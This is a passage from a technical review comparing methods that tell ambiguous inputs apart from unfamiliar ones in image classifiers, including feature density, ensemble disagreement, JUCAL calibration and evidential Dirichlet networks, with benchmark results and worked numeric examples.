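Entropy was high for the most ambiguous digits and low for clear ones. For clothing, it took almost any value, from low to high, and overlapped heavily with the values for ambiguous digits. (Some of the link between entropy and ambiguity was built in, because classifiers had helped to choose the digits, but the researchers trained new networks for the test.) The AUROCs for separating clothing from all the digits were:

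| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16, with no residual connections | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Density separated the clothing from the digits almost perfectly in the constrained network, with an AUROC of 0.999, but did worse than entropy in LeNet. Half the digits were ambiguous, so 0.999 is the average of the AUROCs for clothing against clear digits and clothing against ambiguous digits. Neither can exceed 1, so the AUROC against ambiguous digits, the comparison that matters most here, must have been at least 0.998. By the same arithmetic, the figure for entropy could have been as low as 0.66.

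The pattern agrees with the 16-detector comparison by Weiss and colleagues. But both studies included ambiguous digits in the training data, and their unseen classes were clothing, which looks nothing like a digit. A ninth skin disease would be a much harder case for a classifier trained on eight, because it would look more like the known classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether the separation helps choose which images to label. They began with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when they picked the images with the lowest density, but its accuracy peaked at about 50% when they picked those with the highest entropy, presumably because most of the labels went to ambiguous digits from which the network learned little.

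In another check, they trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The average density of the test images rose steeply as the training set grew, while their average entropy stayed between 0.66 and 0.83. One would expect this if density tracks the model's lack of knowledge and entropy tracks ambiguity in the data. But some of the rise may be because, with 1% of the data, each class has only about 120 images, too few to fit a Gaussian over several hundred features.

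### From CIFAR-10 to later benchmarks

On photographs, the gains were smaller. Mukhoti and colleagues compared entropy and energy from ordinary networks with density from constrained ones:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Entropy | Energy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.875 |
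| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.539 | 0.594 |

In 2021, an AUROC of 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was among the best results for a single network. But house numbers are easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of unseen classes that classifiers tend to mistake for known ones, density was only slightly better than guessing. Energy added almost nothing to entropy in the first four comparisons.

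The constraint accounts for some of density's advantage over entropy. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect house numbers, the constraint raised entropy's AUROC from 0.774 to 0.854, and using density instead added only 0.021 more. For Tiny ImageNet, density did worse than entropy in the ordinary network (0.781 against 0.815) and slightly better in the constrained one. On CIFAR-10, removing spectral normalisation but keeping the residual connections lowered density's AUROC for house numbers only from 0.979 to 0.961. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more.

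Later studies are less favourable to methods of this kind. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods in one software package. One was SNGP, which uses spectral normalisation like DDU but replaces the last layer with one that takes distance into account. SNGP scored 0.884 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and a group of separately trained networks scored 0.948. Mukhoti and colleagues had measured 0.940 for SNGP on the same datasets, so the score seems to depend a good deal on the details of the network and its training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives the same warning about single-network methods in general.

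Hofman and colleagues also tested DDU for choosing which examples to label next. They scored each method by how quickly accuracy rose with the number of labels. On CIFAR-10, choosing by DDU's epistemic score gave 0.814, compared with 0.794 for choosing at random and 0.815 for choosing images whose two highest probabilities were closest. On one of two tabular datasets, it gave 0.693, far below the 0.875 for random choice. The large advantage on Dirty-MNIST may therefore depend on a pool of almost entirely ambiguous images.

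*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for a density score and about 0.90 for an energy score on strongly shifted data, but the two scores were computed on different networks. The density score performed worse as the representations of known and unfamiliar inputs overlapped more.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner had more success with laser scans of streets. Their network assigns each pixel of a scan to one of 19 classes, such as cars or roads, and they tested it on objects outside those classes, including animals and rubbish bins. They described each class's features with two Gaussians, drew 20 plausible versions of these Gaussians and measured how much the resulting labels disagreed. The AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.876 for a plain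 version of the Gaussian model and 0.730 for the entropy of several networks' averaged output. But catching 95% of the unseen pixels meant also flagging 40% of the known ones.

This score is meant to separate ambiguous pixels of known classes from unseen objects better than entropy does, but it may not separate them completely. Where two classes have almost the same density, small changes to the Gaussians will flip the label, so the 20 versions can also give different labels to an ambiguous pixel.

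### Unseen inputs that land on known features

Feature density fails when a network gives an unseen input the same features as a known one, which researchers call feature collapse. Suppose a skin classifier can separate its eight diagnoses by colour and outline alone, so it discards texture. A ninth disease with melanoma's colour and outline but a different texture would then get melanoma's features. Its density would be as high as a real melanoma's, and no density formula could correct this, because the features no longer contain the texture. Dogs and cats overlap in this way in Li, Lu and colleagues' network, and their oracle's errors reflect this kind of information loss.

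Mukhoti and colleagues trained small networks on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. The density from a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation was high only near the training points. A similar network without residual connections didn't give a reliable density.

Preserving distances can help only if the unseen input is already far from the known ones. The constraint applies to distances between input images, which are a poor guide to what the images show. Moving a mole to the other side of the picture changes thousands of pixels, while adding a small patch of unusual texture changes few. Images of a ninth disease could therefore stay close to images of melanoma even in a network that preserved every distance.

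The training task also determines which differences the features capture. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 160 networks trained on fetal ultrasound images. Some learned to recognise the part of the body, others the scanner model, the image type or the mother's weight group. The researchers applied eight uncertainty scores, including entropy and DDU. Networks trained to recognise the scanner were almost always best at flagging images from other hospitals. Those trained to recognise the part of the body were by far the best at flagging other views from the same source.

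Scores from scanner networks were better than scores from body-part networks for spotting images from elsewhere, but worse for deciding when the body-part classifier should refuse to answer. An unusual scanner doesn't necessarily make the anatomy hard to recognise, so a clinic may need separate measurements for whether an image is unfamiliar and whether its label is doubtful.

Density also depends on a feature's scale, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out. Suppose a feature has a density of 0.2 at the value 1 and 0.1 at the value 3, so the value 3 looks rarer. If we replace the feature with its logarithm, the densities at those two points become 0.2 and 0.3, and the value 1 looks rarer. The paper also shows that density gives the best possible AUROC if unseen inputs are spread evenly over the space. But whether they are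 spread evenly also depends on the scale, so a developer can't use this result to choose features.

### Ambiguous inputs far from every class centre

A distance score can make the opposite mistake and treat an ambiguous input from known classes as unfamiliar. DUQ, a 2020 method, learns a centre for each class and measures certainty only by similarity to the nearest centre, which falls exponentially with distance. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the features of an ambiguous input lie between two centres, so the input seems far from both and gets the same kind of score as an input from an unseen class.

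Suppose two centres are 10 units apart and the similarity is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the nearest centre. An ambiguous digit halfway between the centres has d = 5 and a similarity of 0.000004. An input from an unseen class that lies 5 units from one centre, on the side away from the other, has the same similarity.

DDU's formula alone doesn't solve this. With two equally common classes and Gaussians of standard deviation 1 around the same centres, the density halfway between them is only twice the density at the outer point, and both are tiny compared with the density at a centre. DDU avoided the problem on Dirty-MNIST, probably because half of the training set was ambiguous. Ambiguous training digits stretch each class's Gaussian towards its neighbours. If they raised the standard deviation along the line between the centres to 3, the density at the midpoint would be about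 half that at a centre, and a sensible threshold would accept the midpoint.

If a classifier were trained only on clear examples, density would remain low at the midpoint between two classes, so DDU would label an ambiguous lesion as unfamiliar. The label would be correct in that the network has seen nothing like the lesion, but the doctor would not learn from it that two known diagnoses both fit. The same could happen with collision tumours, since most training sets probably contain few or none.

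A stretched Gaussian also has a drawback, because it is symmetrical and extends as far away from the neighbouring class as towards it. In the example, this raises the density at the outer point to about a quarter of that at a centre, although no training image lies there. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) notes more generally that density methods assume a shape for the data that may be wrong, whereas methods based on distances to individual training examples do not assume a shape.

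### Combining ambiguity and atypicality

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, use distances to training examples to compute both kinds of score. Their method, DuFP, ranks unlabelled test inputs so that people can check the likeliest errors first. For an input with features φ, it finds the distance r_k to a near neighbour in each class k. It uses a more distant neighbour for larger classes, so that it always looks at the same fraction η of each class. The estimated density is

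f_k(φ) = η / (V · r_k^D),

where D is the number of features and V is the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius 1.

From these densities and the class frequencies, Bayes' rule gives a probability P(k | φ) for each class. If a is the class that the network predicts and b is its strongest competitor, the two scores are

ambiguity = P(b | φ) / P(a | φ)  and  atypicality = 1 / f_a(φ).

In an example with two equally common classes and two features, one input is at a distance of 0.1 from its neighbours in each class, and another is at a distance of 1. Both have an ambiguity of 1, the value for an exact tie, but the second has 100 times the atypicality of the first. The scores therefore distinguish the same two situations that the midpoints of the small and large triangles represent.

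DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the whole test set, and adds the two together:

combined score = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Methods scored higher the earlier they ranked the misclassified inputs. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 tests and second in the other four. Its lead over softmax entropy was small on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (78.8 against 77.8) and large on a set of house-number images, half of them adversarial (65.8 against 50.3). Its ranking was usually best with a small positive weight λ on atypicality, which defaults to 0.2. Replacing the neighbour distances with one Gaussian per class, as in DDU, made the results worse.

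Every input in these tests belonged to a known class, so the tests measured how well the combined score finds errors, not whether it identifies the cause of a near-uniform output. Adding the scores makes sense for finding errors, because they can occur on both borderline and strange inputs. But a doctor can't tell from the sum why an output is near-uniform. With λ = 0.2, a lesion with an ambiguity of 1 and an atypicality of 0 gets a combined score of 0.8, and so does a lesion with 0.8 on both. Only the separate scores show that the first is a typical borderline case and the second is also unlike most of the training data.

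Two other details would need to change before a clinic could use the scores this way. DuFP rescales the scores over a whole batch, so one patient's result would depend on the other patients in the batch. It also scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances, which removes a clue, because unfamiliar images often have shorter feature vectors.

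## Whether several models, or a distribution over probabilities, separate the two causes

A single network gives one probability vector per image, which doesn't show whether another equally accurate network would have given a similar one. Developers can check by training an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's output is usually the average of its members' vectors. The members should give similar vectors where training examples are plentiful, because the data constrain their outputs there, but they can differ elsewhere. If the average is near-uniform, similar vectors would therefore suggest that the image has features of several classes, while differing vectors would suggest that it is unfamiliar.

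### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Suppose M networks give the vectors P₁, …, P_M for one image, and P̄ is their average. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

H(P̄) = (1/M)(H(P₁) + … + H(P_M)) + (1/M)(KL(P₁ ‖ P̄) + … + KL(P_M ‖ P̄)).

The first part is the networks' average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is their disagreement, or mutual information, which measures how far the individual vectors lie from the average. It is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With three networks and three classes, very different outputs can have the same average:

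| Outputs of the three networks | Average output | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.8 to a different class and 0.1 to the others | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Each is certain of a different class | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues compare the first row to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the last row to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. A patient would want to know which had happened, but the average doesn't show which.

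The split has two limits that matter most for near-uniform outputs. When the average output is uniform over K classes, average entropy and disagreement must add up to ln K, so one can rise only if the other falls. A lesion that is both borderline and unlike the training images therefore can't score high on both. Disagreement among M networks also can't exceed ln M. If five networks are each certain of a different one of eight diagnoses, the other three diagnoses get zero probability. For the average output to be uniform over all eight, the networks' average entropy must be at least ln 8 − ln 5 ≈ 0.47 nats, even if lack of knowledge is the only cause.

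The interpretation also assumes that networks produce different outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect this, since each network becomes certain of one class far from the data, and that class may differ between networks. But if the outputs move towards the class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues found, the networks will agree. With balanced classes, every network would then output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an unseen disease, as in the first row, and the disease would look ambiguous.

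In practice, disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) reports a two-class example in which average entropy was high where the classes overlapped and disagreement was high where data were scarce. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested real unseen classes, using networks trained on CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble's average disagreement was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 images.

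But a higher average doesn't guarantee good detection. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) used six networks to classify the spectra of short-lived astronomical events. Using their disagreement to detect anomalous objects gave an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with 0.996 for a dedicated detector. The paper therefore uses disagreement only to interpret objects the detector has flagged. High disagreement suggests a new kind of object, while low disagreement suggests a known kind in disguise.

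The split also depends on the loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe disagreement as how much the expected log loss would fall if the true probabilities were known. If the loss instead counts only wrong top labels, disagreement is zero whenever all the networks rank the same class first. This measure worked best for choosing new examples to label, while the log-loss measure worked best for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

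### Calibrating the two parts separately

How much the networks disagree about an image depends partly on how they were trained. Training each one on a different random sample of the data increases disagreement, and strong regularisation can reduce it. Ordinary temperature scaling of the averaged output can't correct this, because it doesn't change the share of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement.

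JUCAL uses two constants instead. If z_m is the list of logits from network m and z̄ is the average over the networks, the adjusted logits are

((1 − c₂) z̄ + c₂ z_m) / c₁.

The constant c₁ is a temperature and mainly changes average entropy. c₂ moves the networks' logits closer together when it is below 1 and further apart when it is above 1. JUCAL then applies softmax to each network's logits and averages the results. It sets the two constants to the values that give the lowest log loss on held-out labelled examples.

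Suppose three networks give the logits (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and c₁ is 1. Disagreement is 0.27 nats with c₂ = 0.5, 0.73 with c₂ = 1 and 1.06 with c₂ = 2. The average output is uniform in all three cases. The same near-uniform output could therefore look mostly ambiguous or mostly unfamiliar depending on c₂, which is never adjusted in many ensembles.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues report that JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% in text classification. In their ensembles of 50 networks, disagreement was lower on all six datasets when the networks were trained on 100% of the data rather than 10%, while average entropy showed no consistent downward trend. Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively, should behave this way. But JUCAL sets both constants using examples of known classes, so this calibration doesn't test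 whether the networks disagree by the right amount about unseen classes.

### Five networks judging facial expressions

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift in Facial Expression Recognition*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested whether the two parts can guide decisions. They used FERPlus, a dataset in which ten people voted on which of eight emotion categories fit each face. The votes measure ambiguity without relying on a classifier.

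The researchers fine-tuned five copies of a DINOv2 network on the majority labels. The copies classified between 78% and 85% of the test faces correctly, and their average output classified 86% correctly. They retrained every layer because, in an earlier version that varied only the final layer, the disagreement between copies didn't change when the images were altered.

They measured human disagreement as the share of votes that did not go to the most popular emotion. They compared this with the networks' outputs using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested whether each part of the entropy could detect images corrupted by noise, blur, a covered centre, changed brightness or pixelation, each at five strengths.

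| Measurement | Rank correlation with human disagreement | AUROC for corrupted images, all strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the five networks | 0.66 | 0.587 |
| Disagreement between the five networks | 0.59 | 0.599 |
| Output of one network trained on the votes | 0.67 | 0.526 |

Average entropy correlated more strongly with human disagreement than model disagreement did, and the difference was statistically reliable. But model disagreement's correlation with human disagreement was still 0.59, far higher than it should have been if model disagreement measured only unfamiliarity. High model disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a face is unfamiliar, because people are also likely to disagree about that face. Average entropy and model disagreement were also almost equally good at detecting corruption.

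Model disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.70 at the strongest corruption level, compared with 0.66 for a single network's highest probability. Disagreement did worse than the single network when the centre of the face was covered.

A blurred smile is still a smile, so corrupting an image does not create an unseen class. Blur also hides information, so it should raise average entropy even in a perfect ensemble. A set of 176 images without faces was closer to an unseen class, and model disagreement detected them with an AUROC of 0.75. On RAF-DB, a different collection of faces, the AUROC was only 0.54, although accuracy fell to about 71%. Inoshita and Ueno consider this low score desirable because the new faces differed only mildly from the training faces. But a clinic whose classifier lost that much accuracy would probably still want a warning.

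Their rule for handling an image has three steps:

1. Reject the image as out-of-distribution and send it to a person if model disagreement is above a threshold.
2. Otherwise, defer if average entropy is above a second threshold, which means reporting the face together with its ambiguity.
3. Otherwise, accept the top label.

Like the earliest combined reject rules, it checks for unfamiliarity first, so it rejects images that are both unfamiliar and ambiguous, which is the safer error.

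Inoshita and Ueno tested the ensemble rule on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. With thresholds that rejected 70% of the corrupted images, it kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, while a rule based on a single network's highest probability kept 9.8%.

However, rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The AUROC for ranking corrupted images above ambiguous clean ones was 0.42 with model disagreement and 0.38 with the single network's highest probability. Both are below 0.5, so both measures usually ranked an ambiguous clean face above a corrupted one. Many of the corrupted images may still have been easy to recognise. The rule improved on a poor baseline, but in this test it would have rejected most of the faces it was meant to keep.

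Some of the improvement also came from using five networks. In a comparison averaged over 30 runs, model disagreement scored 0.49 and the entropy of the ensemble's average output scored 0.45. That gap is smaller than the one between the ensemble and the single network. The researchers also trained a small classifier on seven measurements from the ensemble, including both parts of the entropy. On types of corruption not seen in training, the classifier scored 0.48 and model disagreement alone scored 0.43.

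### Do the two parts stay separate?

The overlap in the face study also appeared in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, where Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied the same split to twelve methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation between estimates of unfamiliarity and ambiguity is expected, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images and networks should know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated, using a related split, that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 with two unrelated measurements, a Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliarity and an ordinary network's output for ambiguity. That supports DDU's approach of measuring the two separately. But DDU came last in their test of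 detecting corrupted images, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis detector came first only when the corruption was as strong as in the images used to tune it.

Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty by different methods doesn't always separate them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods and still found a strong correlation between the estimates. The paper considers whether this comes mainly from the many easy cases, in which both estimates are low. Either way, a correlation over the whole test set is a poor guide to near-uniform outputs. Their total entropy is almost fixed, so as one part of it rises, the other must fall. The useful test would be whether the balance between the two parts differs between inputs with features of several classes and inputs from an unseen class, which these correlations don't measure.

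de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test for another reason. If difficult images really are both more ambiguous and less familiar, good estimates of the two should be correlated. In a version from February 2026, they instead change one cause at a time. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change disagreement but leave average entropy alone. Shuffling some of the training labels should do the reverse.

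For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, disagreement passed this test because it was almost uncorrelated with accuracy when label noise reduced accuracy (a correlation of 0.015). Average entropy failed because it was strongly correlated with accuracy when the amount of training data changed (an absolute correlation of 0.947). In such an ensemble, high disagreement would be a fairly specific sign of missing knowledge, but high average entropy would not be a specific sign of ambiguity. However, the experiment used averages over whole datasets, and the missing knowledge concerned known classes with too few examples, so it doesn't show that the two measures separate the causes for a single image from an unseen class.

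When de Jong and colleagues instead fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, disagreement became very small and both unwanted correlations were above 0.9. The five networks in the face study also began with the same pretrained weights, which may help explain the correlation of 0.59. This is a practical problem for medicine, where developers often start from a pretrained network because they have too few images to train one from scratch.

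Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, also found that starting from pretrained weights made the two parts harder to separate. Their main proposal is to divide disagreement among the classes. If μ_k is the average probability of class k and σ_k² is its variance across the networks, the class's share is approximately

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k).

Suppose three networks give melanoma, mole and keratosis the probabilities (1/3, 2/3, 0), (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The average is uniform, but melanoma's share of the disagreement is 0, while the other two classes have shares of 0.11 each. The networks agree about the chance of melanoma and disagree only about how to divide the rest. A doctor learns more from these shares than from the total disagreement. The formula for the shares is only approximate, and here they sum to 0.22 when the exact disagreement is 0.31. In a test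 on photographs of the retina, Toure and Stephens used the shares of the dangerous classes to decide which cases to refer, which reduced their measure of missed dangerous cases by 34.7% compared with using total disagreement.

Another response is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate weights for each, training one set to predict the model's errors and the other to predict ambiguity in the labels. On five datasets with ambiguous labels, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates. To do the same, a clinic would need several doctors' opinions on many training images. The error estimate would also be learned from known classes, so it would be an imperfect guide to unseen ones.

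### One network that gives a distribution

Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Some researchers instead train a single network to describe how an ensemble's outputs might be spread. For each image, it gives K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors. If S is their sum, the average probability of class k is

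m_k = α_k / S,

and the standard deviation of that probability is

√(m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)).

The Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1) make every probability vector over three classes equally likely, while (100, 100, 100) puts almost all the probability on vectors close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first should therefore describe an image about which the network has no information, and the second an image that is known to be ambiguous.

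| Parameters | Average vector | Standard deviation of each probability | Average entropy (nats) | Disagreement (nats) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 1 |
| (100, 100, 100) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Vacuity, K/S, measures how little evidence the network has. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set each α_k to 1 plus the evidence for class k, exp(z_k). With no evidence, every α_k is 1 and vacuity is 1. Dividing each α_k by S discards the total evidence, much as softmax discards the common level of the logits, so these methods also keep S.

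In the table, the evenly spread distribution, which represents complete ignorance about the vector, has a disagreement (mutual information) of 0.27, while three networks that are each certain of a different class have 1.10. Some critics argue that complete ignorance should have the higher value, because the three networks' certainty seems to be evidence that the image isn't ambiguous. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues reply that networks tend to become certain far from the training data whatever the image shows, so their certainty shouldn't count as evidence. They suggest treating every value above that of the evenly spread distribution as high.

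*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses another format, in which the network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If the network has no evidence favoring any diagnosis, it could put all its belief on the set {melanoma, mole, keratosis}. If a lesion has features of all three, it could put a third of its belief on each diagnosis separately. The beliefs differ, although both assignments convert to the same probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

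### How training sets the spread

A model whose output format can express ignorance must still be trained to output the right values. Prior networks, introduced in 2018, use outliers for this training. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) gives the target for an outlier as (1, 1, …, 1). For an image of a known class, the developer adds a large number ν to the parameter of the correct class. With three classes and ν = 297, the target for a clear image of the first class is (298, 1, 1).

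Shen and colleagues prove what the later version of this loss teaches. For an image whose true class probabilities are P(k | x), the best parameters are

α_k = 1 + ν P(k | x).

The network should output (100, 100, 100) for an image if similar training images carry the three labels equally often, and (1, 1, 1) if the image is an outlier. In principle, the method therefore separates the two causes of a near-uniform output.

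The value 100 in the formula comes from the developer's choice of ν and would be the same after ten training images or ten million, so the spread doesn't measure how much the network has learned about a lesion. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty on test images of known classes hardly changed. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also varied with the developer's settings, although it should depend only on the data.

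Evidential deep learning, also from 2018, needs no outliers. It rewards evidence for the correct class and adds a penalty that pulls the output towards (1, 1, …, 1). In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues divide such methods by how they calculate the loss. Some apply it to the average vector, so without a penalty, (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) have the same loss of 1.10, and fitting the data doesn't favour either one.

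Others average the loss over all the vectors in the distribution, which favours having no spread. For two equally common labels, a distribution concentrated on (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.69, while an even spread over all possible vectors has a loss of 1.00. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that minimising such losses concentrates the distribution on a single point. The penalty prevents this, but its strength then determines the spread. Without a penalty on evidence for incorrect classes, a model described in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) became wrongly confident in all its predictions.

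Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They also point out that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires only a ranking. A doctor doesn't need vacuity to measure the amount of evidence exactly, as long as it is reliably higher for unseen diseases than for ambiguous lesions. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* likewise treats the spread as a useful heuristic, and uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the spread from collapsing.

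Shen and colleagues explain that the ranking can work because the negative logarithm of S behaves like the energy score, and training a prior network resembles the energy fine-tuning of Liu, Owens and colleagues. The Dirichlet distribution adds little to this. On CIFAR-10, smaller penalties (larger values of ν) always improved detection, as expected of an energy detector that benefits from a wider gap. A prior network can give ambiguous and outlying images the same average vector but different totals. As with outlier exposure, its success with unseen classes depends on the choice of outliers.

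Hölle and colleagues show that the approach can work very well with suitable outliers. They wanted to find unknown objects in street scenes without flagging rare known ones, such as bicycles. They pasted objects from other datasets into training images, then trained a small evidential classifier to distinguish the features of these objects from those of known ones. Its output estimates how much more common a feature is among unknown objects than among known ones, which is close to the ratio that Li, Lu and colleagues say a detector needs. The average false positive rate over five benchmarks was 2.5%. This is strong evidence that the method detects unknown objects, but it doesn't show that the spread measures lack of knowledge.

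Shen and colleagues return to ensembles to give the spread a firmer meaning. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their outputs. Running the final network takes no more computation than running any single network, although training takes more. This method and an earlier one of the same kind detected out-of-distribution images better than the other evidential methods, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The new method's epistemic uncertainty also responded properly to the amount of data.

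The Dirichlet network can be no more informative than the ensemble it copies. Shen and colleagues assume that, as the data grow, the ensemble's networks will come to agree about known inputs but continue to disagree about unseen ones. An experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because uncertainty faded and detection got worse with more data.
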